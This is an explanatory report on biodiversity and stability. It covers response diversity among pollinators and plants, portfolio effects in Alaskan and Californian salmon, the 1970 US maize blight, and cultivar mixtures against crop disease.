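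Other kinds of stress have also reduced synchrony. *Maintenance of Positive Diversity-Stability Relations along a Gradient of Environmental Stress* reports an experiment with average variance ratios of 2.9 in the controls, 2.4 under medium stress and 1.19 under high stress. Gonzalez and Loreau describe a similar change in a Canadian lake that researchers acidified. Groups with many species, such as phytoplankton, had variance ratios below 1 in the acidified lake and above 1 in an untreated lake nearby. Groups with fewer species, including the fish, had ratios near 1, but this did not mean that they had withstood the acid. They lost species, and their total biomass fell because no remaining species grew enough to make up for the loss.

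## Response diversity and functional redundancy

When a species declines, its function in the ecosystem continues only if another species can perform it and withstand whatever caused the decline. These two abilities depend on different traits. Effect traits determine what a species does in its ecosystem, such as how much pollen a bee leaves on a flower. Response traits, such as the temperature at which a bee stops flying, determine how a species fares when conditions change. A community has functional redundancy if several of its species perform the same function, and response diversity if those species react differently to a given disturbance.

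A community can have plenty of redundancy but no response diversity. Suppose ten bee species each supply a tenth of a crop's pollination in one field, and all stop flying above 32 °C. In another field, three species each supply a third, and they stop flying above 28, 34 and 40 °C respectively.

| Temperature | Pollination from ten species with the same limit | Pollination from three species with different limits |
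|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 100% | 100% |
| 30 °C | 100% | 67% |
| 33 °C | 0% | 67% |
| 36 °C | 0% | 33% |
| 42 °C | 0% | 0% |

The three species protect the crop better than the ten on hot days, but not on warm days, when the least tolerant of the three has already stopped flying. The ten species protect it better against a disease that wipes out one species at random, because the field loses 10% of its pollination instead of 33%. In the heat, a single species that flew at up to 40 °C would protect the crop better than either group. Response diversity helps here only because it makes a heat-tolerant species more likely to be present.

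Pollinator species differ in the temperatures they prefer. Kühsel and Blüthgen (2015), in *High diversity stabilizes the thermal resilience of pollinator communities in intensively managed grasslands*, estimated the temperature preferences of 511 species of flies, bees, beetles and butterflies in 40 grasslands. Temperature explained 84% of the variation in pollinator activity across species and sites. Their resilience figures are projections from these preferences, not measurements taken during a heatwave.

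### From redundancy to response diversity

The ecologist Brian Walker made an early version of the argument in 1992. As Griffin and colleagues summarise it, a diverse community should resist a disturbance better because it is more likely to contain species that tolerate the disturbance. They add that this insurance depends on redundancy, since the tolerant species must be able to replace the others, and on species within each functional group responding differently.

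Elmqvist, Folke, Walker and colleagues (2003) named the second condition in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience*. They defined response diversity as the diversity of responses to environmental change among species that contribute to the same ecosystem function. One species can insure against the loss of another only if both contribute to the same function. A meadow might contain a grass that tolerates drought and a clover that doesn't, but the grass can't fix nitrogen, so it can't replace the clover's contribution.

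Elmqvist and colleagues thought response diversity was especially important for how an ecosystem renews and reorganises itself after a change. They advised managers to pay special attention to it when planning restoration.

### An experiment with microbes

Shahid Naeem and Shibin Li tested the value of redundancy in 1997, in an experiment described in San Diego Earth Times' *Demonstrating the benefits of biodiversity*. They filled petri dishes with single-celled algae, bacteria that decomposed dead matter, and consumers such as amoebae and paramecia. They varied the number of species in each group and followed the dishes for 57 days. Replicate dishes with more species per group were more consistent in biomass and density.

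Naeem and Li's experiment tested redundancy rather than response diversity, because it varied how many species shared a function, not how differently those species responded to a disturbance. Its results were "consistent" in the sense that replicate dishes resembled each other, not that each dish stayed steady over time.

Griffin and colleagues consider the result hard to interpret because of confounding factors. In general, richer replicates have more species in common, as the 16-species plots at Cedar Creek do, so they may resemble each other even if redundancy has no effect. Morin and McGrady-Steed reanalysed their own experiment from the same year and traced its reported effect to variability among replicates.

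Redundancy can still steady a function over time through averaging alone. Griffin and colleagues describe a 28-day stream experiment with up to 16 species of fungi that decompose dead matter. Extra species did not change the average rate of decomposition, but they made decomposition steadier by about as much as statistical averaging predicts.

### Wild bees and farmland

Crop pollination is a good test of response diversity, because many wild bee species pollinate the same crops and farmland affects them differently. Winfree and Kremen (2008), in *Are ecosystem services stabilized by differences among species?*, looked for several stabilizing mechanisms in two data sets on crop pollination by wild bees, including response diversity and density compensation, in which some species become more abundant as others decline. The bee species that visited watermelon differed in how they responded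 to the amount of natural vegetation nearby.

But differences in response don't guarantee a steadier service. *Response diversity to land use occurs but does not consistently stabilise ecosystem services* (2013) compared blueberry, cranberry and watermelon farms with different amounts of surrounding farmland. Bee species responded differently to farmland in all three crops. When the researchers measured the pollination each species provided, they found response diversity in only two crops, and no general evidence that it stabilised pollination. They concluded that either some other mechanism matters more or ecologists need better measures of response diversity.

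Pollination can decline even when the number of bee visits stays the same, because species differ in how much pollen they deliver per visit. Suppose one species leaves 50 grains per visit and another leaves 5, and each makes ten visits an hour. As farmland expands, the first drops to five visits an hour and the second rises to fifteen. The total is still twenty visits an hour, but the pollen delivered falls from 550 grains an hour to 325.

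In other cases the service did not decline when an important species did. *Diversity matters*, a study of chayote, a vine grown for its fruit, found that a stingless bee of the genus *Trigona* was the only visitor whose numbers strongly predicted fruit formation in a normal year. In a drought its visits fell drastically, yet fruit formation did not change. *Diversity matters* attributes this to density compensation by other pollinators. The plants may also have received more visits than they needed in the normal year.

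*Wild insect diversity increases inter-annual stability in global crop pollinator communities* shows that the other species made the pollinator total much steadier where they fluctuated out of step with the dominant species. Where they fluctuated in step with it, the total was about as variable as the dominant species alone.

Intensive farming can also cause most native bees to decline at once. *Crop pollination from native bees at risk from agricultural intensification* reports that native bees could fully pollinate watermelon on organic farms near natural habitat. On all other farms, the bees were much less diverse and abundant, and could not pollinate the crop adequately on their own.

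### When the most useful species are the most sensitive

Suppose three bee species supply 60%, 30% and 10% of a crop's pollination. An insecticide cuts one species' visits by 80%, another's by 50% and the third's by 20%, and the surviving bees do not make extra visits to compensate.

| | Loss of the 60% bee | Loss of the 30% bee | Loss of the 10% bee | Pollination left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most useful bee is the most sensitive | 80% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
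| The most useful bee is the least sensitive | 20% | 50% | 80% | 65% |

The set of responses is the same in both rows, so a measure of response diversity that ignores each bee's contribution can't tell them apart. For n species, with e for a species' contribution and l for the fraction of it lost,

Function lost = n × mean(e) × mean(l) + n × cov(e, l)

The first term is 50 percentage points in both cases. The second adds 15 points when the most useful species are the most sensitive and subtracts 15 when they are the least sensitive. The order of extinction matters for the same reason.

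For crop pollination, the covariance seems to be favourable. Bartomeus and Winfree (2013), in *Pollinator declines*, found that the bees that supply most crop pollination in northeastern North America are not among the declining species and appear to thrive in human-dominated landscapes. *Important Crop Pollinators Respond Less Negatively to Anthropogenic Land Use Than Other Animals* cites a British study with a similar result, in which the dominant crop pollinators became more widespread between 1980 and 2013 while many other bees declined.

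Survivorship may explain some of this, because a bee that farming had already driven out can't be among today's important crop pollinators, even if it once was. The pattern therefore shows that today's main pollinators tolerate current farming, but it is weaker evidence about how they would cope with a new pressure.

Other functions may depend on species that are easier to lose. *Rare Species Support Vulnerable Functions in High-Diversity Ecosystems* (Mouillot, Bellwood and colleagues, 2013) compared the traits of 846 coral reef fishes, 2,979 alpine plants and 662 tropical trees. The study called a function vulnerable if few common species had the combination of traits that probably supports it. Among the species most likely to support the most vulnerable functions (the top 5%), 98% of the fish, 89% of the alpine plants and 52% of the trees were rare across their region. Although these communities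 contain hundreds or thousands of species, their redundancy is concentrated in the more common combinations of traits.

Mouillot and colleagues inferred functions from traits rather than measuring them, so an unusual species may not do anything important. But they cite one that does, the batfish *Platax pinnatus*, which helped a reef recover after algae had taken it over, when many common plant-eating fish could not.

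### How to measure a response

The quickest way to estimate response diversity is to measure how widely species differ in traits that should affect their tolerance of stress, such as rooting depth. But the same trait can also affect a plant's role in the ecosystem. Deep roots help a plant survive drought and also change how much water it takes from the soil. Variation in such a trait could mean that species respond differently to stress, affect the ecosystem differently, or both.

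A more direct method is to fit each species' performance to an environmental gradient. Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026), in *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*, did this for 96 plant species in 150 German grassland plots. They ranked the plots by a land-use index combining fertiliser, mowing and grazing, and traced how each species' abundance changed along it. Under more intensive use, 47 species were more abundant, 39 were less abundant and 10 showed no consistent trend. The researchers scored the difference between each pair of species' responses from 0 (identical) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). A community's response diversity was the spread of its species' responses, weighted by abundance.

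They then tested whether this measure predicted stability. They cut turf from 39 of the plots, divided each piece into quarters and moved all 156 quarters to a garden in Marburg. Each quarter of a piece received a different combination of one or two cuts a year, with or without fertiliser. Two years later, turf with higher initial response diversity had changed less in greenness, a proxy for productivity. It also tended to lose species without replacing them, whereas turf with low response diversity tended to replace the species it lost.

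So a community can use up its insurance. After land use intensifies, the species that remain are those that do well under intensive use, and they respond more alike. Response diversity fell in turf that received more intensive treatment than it had in the field, which leaves the community less prepared for another change.

The experiment is a fair test because its treatments changed the same conditions that Pitzer and colleagues had used to measure the responses. But they compared greenness on only two dates, one in June and one in August two years later, so some of the change may be seasonal.

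Researchers can also model the response of a whole mixture. In *Combining field experiments and predictive models to assess potential for increased plant diversity*, Mason, Palmer and colleagues (2017) used short field trials in New Zealand to model how two pastures respond to weather and soil moisture. One contained only ryegrass and white clover, both sensitive to drought, while the other added six species, including several that resist drought. Using long-term climate records, the models predicted that the eight-species pasture would have a consistently lower CV across the country. Mason and colleagues note that the added species increase response diversity and make the pasture less sensitive to drought overall. Tolerance alone might therefore explain much of the benefit, as with the bee that flies in temperatures up to 40 °C.

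### Redundancy and insurance in river microbes

Abundance is hard to track for microbes, but researchers can measure which genes are active. Tang, Li and Lu (2026), in *The illusion of functional stability*, sampled 26 sites in a Chinese river basin in two seasons, from reservoirs and streams to sewage pipes and two wastewater treatment plants. They reconstructed 442 microbial genomes and sorted those in each sample into clusters with similar genes for processing carbon, nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur. For each cluster they calculated

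Functional insurance index = mean genetic similarity × (1 − mean correlation in gene activity)

Genetic similarity measures redundancy, and the term in brackets measures response diversity. A cluster scores low if its members are active at the same time, however similar their genes are. Tang and colleagues called a cluster fragile if its similarity was at least 0.30 but its response diversity was below 0.50, and robust if it reached both thresholds. The 72 fragile clusters had a higher average similarity than the 86 robust ones (0.45 against 0.34) but a lower average index (0.08 against 0.24).

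The habitats differed too. Total redundancy here adds up the genetic similarity of all pairs of genomes in a sample, weighted by abundance.

| Habitat | Total redundancy | Insurance index |
|---|---|---|
| Streams | 1.20 | 0.228 |
| Reservoirs | 0.88 | 0.206 |
| Sewage pipes | 2.78 | 0.146 |
| Municipal treatment plant | 1.99 | 0.147 |
| Industrial treatment plant | 0.81 | 0.126 |

Sewage had the most redundancy but less insurance than the streams or reservoirs. The industrial plant didn't fit this pattern, because it had the least of both. Total redundancy tends to rise with the number of genomes in a sample, and after the researchers adjusted for this, it was about the same in every habitat. The data better support the claim that redundancy is a poor guide to insurance than the claim that insurance falls as redundancy rises.

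Whether the index measures insurance is less clear. Tang and colleagues imposed no disturbance, and two samples per site are too few to follow a response over time. Their formula correlates the activity of genomes within a sample, and that correlation may not predict how the same microbes would react to a toxic spill. The formula also multiplies similarity by response diversity, so a cluster with a similarity of 0.3 and a response diversity of 0.8 gets the same score, 0.24, as a cluster with a similarity of 0.8 and a response diversity of 0.3.

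As evidence that the index matters, the researchers report that samples with a higher index held less dissolved carbon dioxide and methane, and that redundancy alone predicted neither gas. They write in the abstract that only the index predicted the gases, but response diversity alone was also correlated with carbon dioxide. Sewage differs from stream water in many ways that affect both gases, so the index's correlation with them doesn't show that insurance was the cause.

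They also found that dissolved organic matter varied less among samples with a high index. This shows similarity between places rather than stability over time. The difference was no longer significant when they split the low-index samples into two groups, one mostly from sewers and the other from treatment plants and sites downstream. The division into high and low is also puzzling, because the stated median of 0.366 is too high for an index that averages 0.176 and is never negative in these data.

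### Disturbances nobody has measured

Response diversity is specific to a disturbance. Three bee species that differ in heat tolerance may all die from the same insecticide, and measuring their responses to heat would not reveal this. Pitzer and colleagues found that intensive land use reduced the diversity of grassland plants' responses to land use. In the grasslands Kühsel and Blüthgen studied, intensive land use was associated with pollinators whose preferred temperatures were more complementary, mainly because of flies that prefer cooler weather. A grassland could therefore lose one kind of response diversity while gaining another.

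Even for a familiar disturbance such as drought, a fitted response covers only the conditions in the data, and the next drought may be more severe than any recorded there.

Walker, Crepin and colleagues argue that people can no longer take response diversity for granted and must design and manage it, in food production, public health and transport as well as in ecosystems. For a known threat such as heat, a manager can choose species by their measured tolerances. The manager can't do this for an unknown threat, so the number of species becomes more important. Suppose each bee species has a one in five chance of surviving a new insecticide, independently of the other species and of its heat tolerance. The field with three bee species has a 49% chance of keeping at least one, while the field with ten has an 89% chance, even though all ten fail in the same heat. If the ten are close relatives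 that all react to the insecticide in the same way, that chance falls to 20%.

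## Salmon portfolios in Bristol Bay and their loss elsewhere

Populations of a single species can insure each other much as different species do, if they respond differently to changing conditions. The best-known example is the sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay in Alaska, which support a large commercial fishery. Sockeye hatch in fresh water, grow at sea and usually return to breed where they hatched. Fish from different streams therefore rarely interbreed, and natural selection can adapt each population to its own site. According to Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks*, sockeye in streams less than a mile apart have detectable genetic differences.

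### Why the same conditions favour different fish

Hilborn, Quinn and colleagues (2003), in *Biocomplexity and fisheries sustainability*, describe the Bristol Bay run as several hundred separate spawning populations. The populations vary widely:

| Feature | Range within Bristol Bay |
|---|---|
| Spawning habitat | Large rivers, small streams, spring-fed ponds, mainland and island beaches |
| Return to fresh water | June to September |
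| Spawning | July to November |
| Years in fresh water before going to sea | 0 to 3 |
| Years at sea | 1 to 4 |

Much of this variation suits the fish to their habitat. Eggs develop slowly in cold water, so sockeye spawn in late July or early August in small, cold streams, and as late as October in large rivers and lakes, which stay warm for longer. In both cases the young emerge in time to feed the following spring. Bears and shallow water favour small, slender adults in the streams. Sockeye that spawn on beaches are less exposed to both and have deeper bodies.

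Because of these differences, the same conditions can help some populations and harm others. In a dry year, adults may struggle to get up the small streams but still reach the lake beaches. Variation in age also spreads risk over time, because fish that hatched together return in different years, so a bad year at sea affects only some of them. In *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010) studied nine Bristol Bay populations and found that greater variation in age was associated with slower population growth over one or two generations but faster growth over longer periods.

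Catch records show that different districts of the bay have produced the most sockeye at different times. Early in the twentieth century, Naknek–Kvichak produced the most, closely followed by the Nushagak. The Nushagak then declined, and by mid-century the fishery depended mainly on Naknek–Kvichak. After conditions in the North Pacific shifted in 1977, catches in Egegik, previously a minor district, grew until they often matched those of Naknek–Kvichak. In the 1990s Naknek–Kvichak declined sharply, and in some years the Nushagak became the most important district.

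Hilborn and colleagues attribute these changes to natural causes, because logging, dams and farming had not damaged the lake systems. They call the evidence that local adaptations caused the different responses "circumstantial". They also credit the fishery's success partly to favourable ocean conditions, a single management agency and limits on who may fish.

### Comparing the run with a single population

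Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010), in *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, used five decades of data to estimate how much this diversity stabilizes the run. They concluded that if the salmon were one homogeneous population, the total run would be 2.2 times as variable and the fishery would close ten times as often. Scientific American reported this as a closure every two or three years instead of every 25.

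Nobody can observe the single population, so researchers have to construct it. Anderson, Cooper and Dulvy (2013), in *Ecological prophets*, describe the usual method:

1. Calculate the CV of each population over time.
2. Take the average of these CVs as the CV of the imaginary single population.
3. Divide it by the CV of the total run.

If all the populations have the same CV, this compares the real run with an extreme case in which every pair of populations has a correlation of 1. For several hundred equal populations, a ratio of 2.2 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.21. If development raised that correlation to 0.4, a serious loss of diversity, the total would become only 1.4 times as variable.

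Closures can increase faster than variability because they happen in the years with the lowest returns. If returns follow a bell curve and fall below the level needed for fishing one year in 25, then making their standard deviation 2.2 times as large puts them below that level about one year in five. That is only a fivefold increase, so the tenfold estimate must also depend on other details, such as how skewed the returns are.

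### California's Central Valley

In spring 2008, managers expected so few Chinook salmon to return to California's Central Valley that they closed the ocean fishery for the first time in its 157-year history. In *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex*, Carlson and Satterthwaite (2011) examined how well the valley's rivers had offset each other's fluctuations. They used estimates of how many adult Chinook nine rivers produced from 1957 to 2008, counting both the fish that were caught and those that returned to spawn. The last column of the table gives the reduction in the coefficient of variation (CV) for the same number of equally abundant, independent rivers.

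| Rivers | Average CV of one river | CV of their total | Reduction | Ideal reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five in the Sacramento basin | 0.71 | 0.44 | 38% | 55% |
| Four in the San Joaquin basin | 1.16 | 0.85 | 27% | 50% |
| All nine | 0.91 | 0.43 | 53% | 67% |

(Carlson and Satterthwaite also give a reduction of 40% for all nine rivers, apparently by comparing their total with the average for the Sacramento rivers alone.)

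Rivers in different basins had an average correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for rivers in the same basin, which favored diversification across basins. But adding the San Joaquin's four rivers to the Sacramento rivers lowered the CV only from 0.44 to 0.43, because those four rivers supplied only about 6% of the fish.

The buffering also weakened over time. Combining the Sacramento rivers reduced the CV by 46% in the first 25 years of the record, but by only 28% in the last 25. The average correlation between these rivers rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Correlations rose slightly in the San Joaquin basin too, but its rivers became more equal in abundance, and the benefit of combining them hardly changed.

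A weak portfolio could have made the collapse worse, but these figures don't show that it caused the collapse. Salmon from all nine rivers go to the same ocean, so a year when few young fish survive there can reduce every run, however different the rivers are.

### When the comparison overstates the benefit

Dividing 0.91 by 0.43 gives a ratio of 2.1 for the Central Valley, almost as high as the 2.2 for Bristol Bay. The two figures come from different sets of populations, but a ratio this high is still odd for a collapsed and heavily altered system.

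This is partly because the simple average counts the small, erratic San Joaquin rivers as much as the large ones. If we weight each river by its abundance, the average CV is 0.70 and the ratio falls to 1.6.

Anderson and his co-authors also pointed out that the usual method assumes the mean–variance exponent z is 2. When z is lower, one population as big as the whole run would vary proportionally less than the average river does, so the usual method exaggerates the benefit of having many populations.

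The proposed method fits a line to the log variance and log mean of the separate populations, then extends it to the size of the total to predict how variable a single population that large would be. The two methods agree when the slope of the line, z, is 2. The estimated slope for Central Valley Chinook was 1.6, which would shrink a 2.1-fold benefit to about 1.4-fold for nine equal rivers. The estimate for Bristol Bay sockeye was 2.2, which would make the benefit slightly larger, so this criticism does not undermine the Alaskan result.

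The problem was more serious for other animals. Across 51 groups of salmon, moth and reef fish populations, the usual method gave a larger estimate of the benefit than the alternative in 84% of cases, by up to sevenfold. For reef fishes, the total was on average 3.6 times as steady as a single population by the usual method, but only 0.9 times as steady by the alternative.

The alternative is not very reliable either, because it predicts the variance of a population far larger than most in the data. When Anderson and his co-authors allowed the line to curve, or averaged the straight and curved versions, the estimated effect of diversity switched from harmful to beneficial for 13 of the 18 reef fishes. They also note that the usual method suits someone who divides fishing effort among several stocks, since one person's fishing barely changes how a stock fluctuates.

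### Rising synchrony and its causes

Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, found that more than 90% of the Chinook populations in the Snake River basin, in Oregon, Washington and Idaho, became more synchronised with one another over 40 years. Hatchery production in the basin rose during that time. Bristol Bay sockeye populations did not generally become more synchronised over the same period.

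Dams and hatcheries could plausibly make populations more alike in several ways:

- **Lost habitat:** Central Valley Chinook once had four large seasonal runs, each made up of several distinct stocks. Dams cut off many of the places where the winter and spring runs bred, and changed the flow and temperature of the water below.
- **Hatchery releases:** Young fish that grow up in similar tanks and reach the sea together meet the same conditions. One study that Carlson and Satterthwaite cite found that hatcheries had produced over 90% of the Chinook caught in the ocean fishery.
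- **Straying:** Hatchery fish often return to the wrong river and breed there, and hatcheries have also moved fish and eggs between rivers. The fall-run populations of different Central Valley rivers are now genetically indistinguishable.
- **Shared obstacles:** Young San Joaquin salmon must all cross a difficult stretch of the delta to reach the sea, so poor conditions there affect every river in the basin.

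Carvalho and colleagues note that Pacific salmon increasingly mature at fewer and younger ages, which spreads their risk across fewer years.

Straying can raise synchrony between rivers without making their total less steady. Suppose two rivers produce equally variable, independent numbers of adults, and a fifth of each river's fish then return to the other. The correlation between the two counts rises from 0 to 0.47. Each count also becomes less variable, because it now averages fish from both rivers, but the total doesn't change. Combining the rivers therefore appears to reduce the CV by only 14%, rather than 29%. Straying can make the total less steady later, if interbreeding makes the two populations respond alike to the ocean or the weather.

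The evidence that synchrony rose is therefore stronger than the evidence about why it rose. Carlson and Satterthwaite did not test the effect of hatcheries, and their correlations give only mixed evidence of one. The three Sacramento rivers with hatcheries had pairwise correlations of 0.49, 0.55 and 0.67, higher than those of any other pair in that basin. In the San Joaquin basin, however, the two most closely correlated rivers had no hatcheries.

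In *Weakening portfolio effect strength in a hatchery-supplemented Chinook salmon population complex* (2015), Satterthwaite and Carlson compared the timing of changes in synchrony with hatchery release practices and environmental conditions. Timing can narrow down the possible causes, but hatchery production, dams and the climate all changed over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate. The contrast with Bristol Bay has a similar weakness because it compares different species in different places.

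Carlson and Satterthwaite recommend rebuilding the San Joaquin populations, preferably by restoring varied habitat rather than adding hatchery fish. Suppose one San Joaquin river averaged 150,000 fish, about as many as the American River in the Sacramento basin, with a CV of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.14 with the Sacramento total. Adding it to the Sacramento rivers would lower the CV of the combined total from 0.44 to 0.39, a much larger reduction than all four San Joaquin rivers provide now.

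### Steady totals and failing rivers

A fishing fleet that can move between districts benefits from a steady total across Bristol Bay, but a village that fishes one river depends on that river's run. Bristol Bay had record catches in the two decades before 2003, yet from the mid-1990s each spawning fish in the Kvichak system produced fewer than one returning adult on average, so the run there would have shrunk even without fishing.

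Price (2021), in *Portfolio simplification*, describes a longer decline among sockeye in the Skeena River in British Columbia, where population diversity fell by 70% over about a century. The total run was no more variable than before, perhaps partly because artificial production supported it. But salmon became scarcer across much of the watershed, a change not visible in the total, and this probably reduced the supply to Indigenous fisheries.

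Recent runs have differed just as sharply between regions. A record 79 million sockeye returned to Bristol Bay in 2022. In 2024, Alaska and Canada agreed to suspend fishing for Canadian-origin Chinook on the Yukon River for seven years, and California's commercial ocean salmon fishery was closed from 2023 through 2025. Alaska's overall catch is a poor measure of how much salmon people on the Yukon can eat.

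Managing a fishery by its total can even cause these local losses. Suppose a fleet catches 60% of all returning salmon without distinguishing between populations. A population that produces three returning adults per spawner grows by 20% each generation, because 1.2 of the three escape the fleet, while one that produces two shrinks by 20%. The total may rise while the weaker population disappears, even though that population might have done better when the climate changed. Hilborn and colleagues point out that nobody in the 1950s or 1960s could have imagined Egegik producing over 20 million fish in a year.

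Bristol Bay's managers reduce this risk by counting the fish that swim past towers on the major rivers and stopping fishing when stocks are low. But these counts combine fish from all the streams and beaches upstream, and Hilborn and colleagues generally lacked the data to tell whether the smaller populations had survived a century of commercial fishing.

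## Crop uniformity, epidemics and mixtures of cultivars

Crop diseases spread because infected plants release spores that can infect their neighbours, whereas the failure of a salmon run in one river does not spread to the next. If all the plants in a field share a weakness, a fungus that exploits it can attack them all, and it spreads faster because every plant its spores reach is a suitable host.

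The table follows a hypothetical fungus that starts on one plant. In each round of infection, spores from every infected plant reach four others, but only susceptible plants catch the disease. The table assumes that healthy plants remain plentiful.

| Share of plants that are susceptible | New infections per infected plant | New infections in the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 256 |
| 50% | 2 | 16 |
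| 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.03 |

Suppose an outbreak starts with one infected plant, and each infected plant in a uniformly susceptible field infects four others in the next round. Halving the share of susceptible plants cuts new infections in the fourth round from 256 to 16. By comparison, a drought that kills only susceptible plants would do half as much damage in the mixed field, because one plant's death doesn't make its neighbour's more likely. The mixed field still reaches 256 new infections, but in the eighth round. Unless susceptible plants are scarce enough to stop the outbreak from growing, a mixture only delays the epidemic, and a long wet season may still give it time to spread.

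### The maize epidemic of 1970

Seed companies make hybrid maize by planting two inbred lines together and letting one pollinate the other. They must stop the female line from pollinating itself, which once meant pulling off its tassels, the male flowers, by hand. The Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made this unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and maize inherits it from the mother. Female plants with the Texas type produce no working pollen, so nobody has to remove their tassels. (The male line can carry genes that restore pollen in the farmer's crop.)

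By 1970, maize with this cytoplasm covered 85% of the US maize area, according to PlantwisePlus Knowledge Bank's *Cochliobolus heterostrophus (southern leaf spot)*. It was sold as many hybrids with different nuclear genes. To make a male-sterile copy of an inbred line, a breeder pollinates a Texas-type plant with that line, then pollinates each generation of offspring with the same line. Each cross halves the nuclear genes left over from the original plant, so after seven crosses less than 1% remain, but the cytoplasm is still the Texas type. Because most of the hybrids shared this cytoplasm, they provided redundancy without response diversity. A farmer who planted equal areas of ten hybrids, drawn at random from a supply that was 85% Texas type, would on average still have had 85% of the land at risk.

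Shortly before the epidemic, a trial in Wisconsin showed that cytoplasm affected corn's susceptibility to a forerunner disease, yellow leaf blight. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes how Deane Arny and a colleague planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. Only the lines with the Texas type were susceptible.

The epidemic came from another fungus, the cause of southern corn leaf blight. According to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, it seldom did much damage in the United States until 1969. Then a new strain, race T, began to attack maize with Texas-type cytoplasm. Race T makes a toxin that selectively harms these plants. In *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018) found the genes for the toxin in ancestral species, which suggests that the genes are very old. If so, the fungus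 may have been able to attack such maize long before seed companies made it common.

The first reports of southern corn leaf blight in 1970 came from southern Florida in February, according to *Corn Panic*, an undated account. By mid-June the disease covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi, and the wind was carrying its spores north. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, estimates that the epidemic destroyed 15% of the crop, at a cost of $1.0 billion. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* puts the loss at about 16%, or roughly $8 billion in current terms.

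*Blight is right* (Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog, 2012) notes that bad weather has sometimes reduced US maize yields more than the 1970 blight did, and contrasts that year with the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993. But the weather in 1970 was good for maize, so bad weather doesn't explain that year's loss.

The recovery was quick. According to Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, researchers had identified the cause and a possible solution by late summer 1970, and two years later the average US yield was 10% higher than ever before. Seed companies went back to maize without the Texas cytoplasm and removed the tassels by hand.

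Ireland's potato blight in the 1840s had far worse consequences than the maize epidemic, although Sidik reports in *Next Pandemic Could Strike Crops, Not People* that the maize epidemic destroyed more calories. Many poor Irish families ate little besides potatoes, whereas Americans had other food. Seed companies could also replace the vulnerable maize within a few seasons, because they knew which component had failed and had an alternative.

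### Bad luck or bad judgment

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful improvement in seed production, whereas textbooks often blame breeders for ignoring the danger of uniformity. Luck affected the timing, since nobody could have predicted when race T would reach the Corn Belt. But Bruns notes that researchers had discovered the mutation in the Philippines in 1961, so the danger was at least partly foreseeable. Luck had much less effect on the scale of the loss, which depended on how much of the crop shared one cytoplasm.

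In response to the epidemic, a committee of the US National Research Council produced *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972). According to *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, a plant breeder's later survey, the committee judged US crops to be genetically vulnerable. It recommended that each crop have more cultivars (cultivated varieties) in wide use, that these be more genetically diverse, and that the government do more to collect and store seed. Growing more cultivars would not alone have prevented the 1970 epidemic, because extra hybrids with the Texas cytoplasm would have had the same weakness.

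### How mixtures slow disease

Growing several cultivars in one field can slow a disease in three ways:

- **Fewer susceptible neighbours:** more spores land on plants they can't infect, as in the table above.
- **Physical barriers:** resistant plants intercept spores that would otherwise reach susceptible ones, especially if the resistant plants are tall or stand in rows between them.
- **Induced resistance:** a spore that fails to infect a plant can still trigger its defences, which then give some protection against strains that could have infected it.

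The first two work only if the cultivars differ in their resistance to the disease in question.

Mixtures also help less against a fungus that mostly reinfects the plant it is already on, since its spores seldom have to cross to a neighbour. The evidence is weaker for insects. A European Commission summary of pest research reports that mixtures reduced the number of plant-eating insects but not the overall damage, although they did reduce damage by insects that eat many kinds of plant.

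### Rice in Yunnan

*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Youyong Zhu and colleagues, 2000) reports the best-known test of cultivar mixtures, which took place in Yunnan, in southwestern China. Farmers there grow a valuable glutinous rice that is susceptible to blast, a serious fungal disease. They planted it among resistant hybrid rice in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, when the trial covered 3,300 hectares. The researchers compared these fields with plots of each rice grown alone.

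Blast on the susceptible varieties was 94% less severe in the mixtures, and these varieties yielded 89% more. Because the 89% applies only to the susceptible varieties, a whole field can gain much less. Suppose the hybrid yields 9 tonnes per hectare alone and the glutinous rice 3, and the glutinous rice occupies a fifth of a mixed field. Without any benefit from mixing, the field would yield 7.2 + 0.6 = 7.8 tonnes per hectare. Raising the glutinous yield by 89% brings the total to 8.3 tonnes, a gain of 7%. The hybrid alone would still yield more, but the mixture could earn more if the glutinous rice sells at a high enough price.

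The higher yield probably had other causes besides reduced disease. According to ECHOcommunity's summary of the study, the glutinous plants were taller and may have received more light in the mixture. Some pairs of varieties the researchers tried did not control blast, so the result applies to well-chosen pairs.

The trial may also have underestimated how much disease large-scale mixing of varieties prevents. A control plot surrounded by mixed fields probably receives fewer spores than it would among other monocultures.

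*Feet of clay* (2007), a post on Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog, reports that the method covered more than 200,000 hectares by 2002 and concludes that it must work. The method's spread is some evidence that it works, but strong links between researchers, advisers, policymakers and farmers may also have helped it spread. *Genetic diversity for sustainable rice blast management in China* (2009), a thesis on the Yunnan system, emphasises those links.

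### Trials with other crops

The average benefit across other crops is much smaller. Reiss and Drinkwater (2018) combined 91 papers on annual food crops other than rice. According to a European Commission summary, mixtures yielded 2.2% more than the average of their cultivars grown alone, though not in sorghum. Their yields were generally steadier from year to year, but not from place to place. Few of the papers reported the variance of their results, so the analysis gave every observation equal weight, regardless of its precision.

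Disease explains some of the variation between trials. *Unfolding the potential of wheat cultivar mixtures* (Borg, Kiaer and colleagues, 2018) reports an average gain of 3.5% across 32 wheat studies. Where disease pressure was high, the gain rose to 6.2%, and each extra cultivar added 3.2 percentage points. An earlier analysis of wheat and barley, which the European Commission also summarises, found effects from −30% to +100%, with no significant gain for spring wheat or winter barley.

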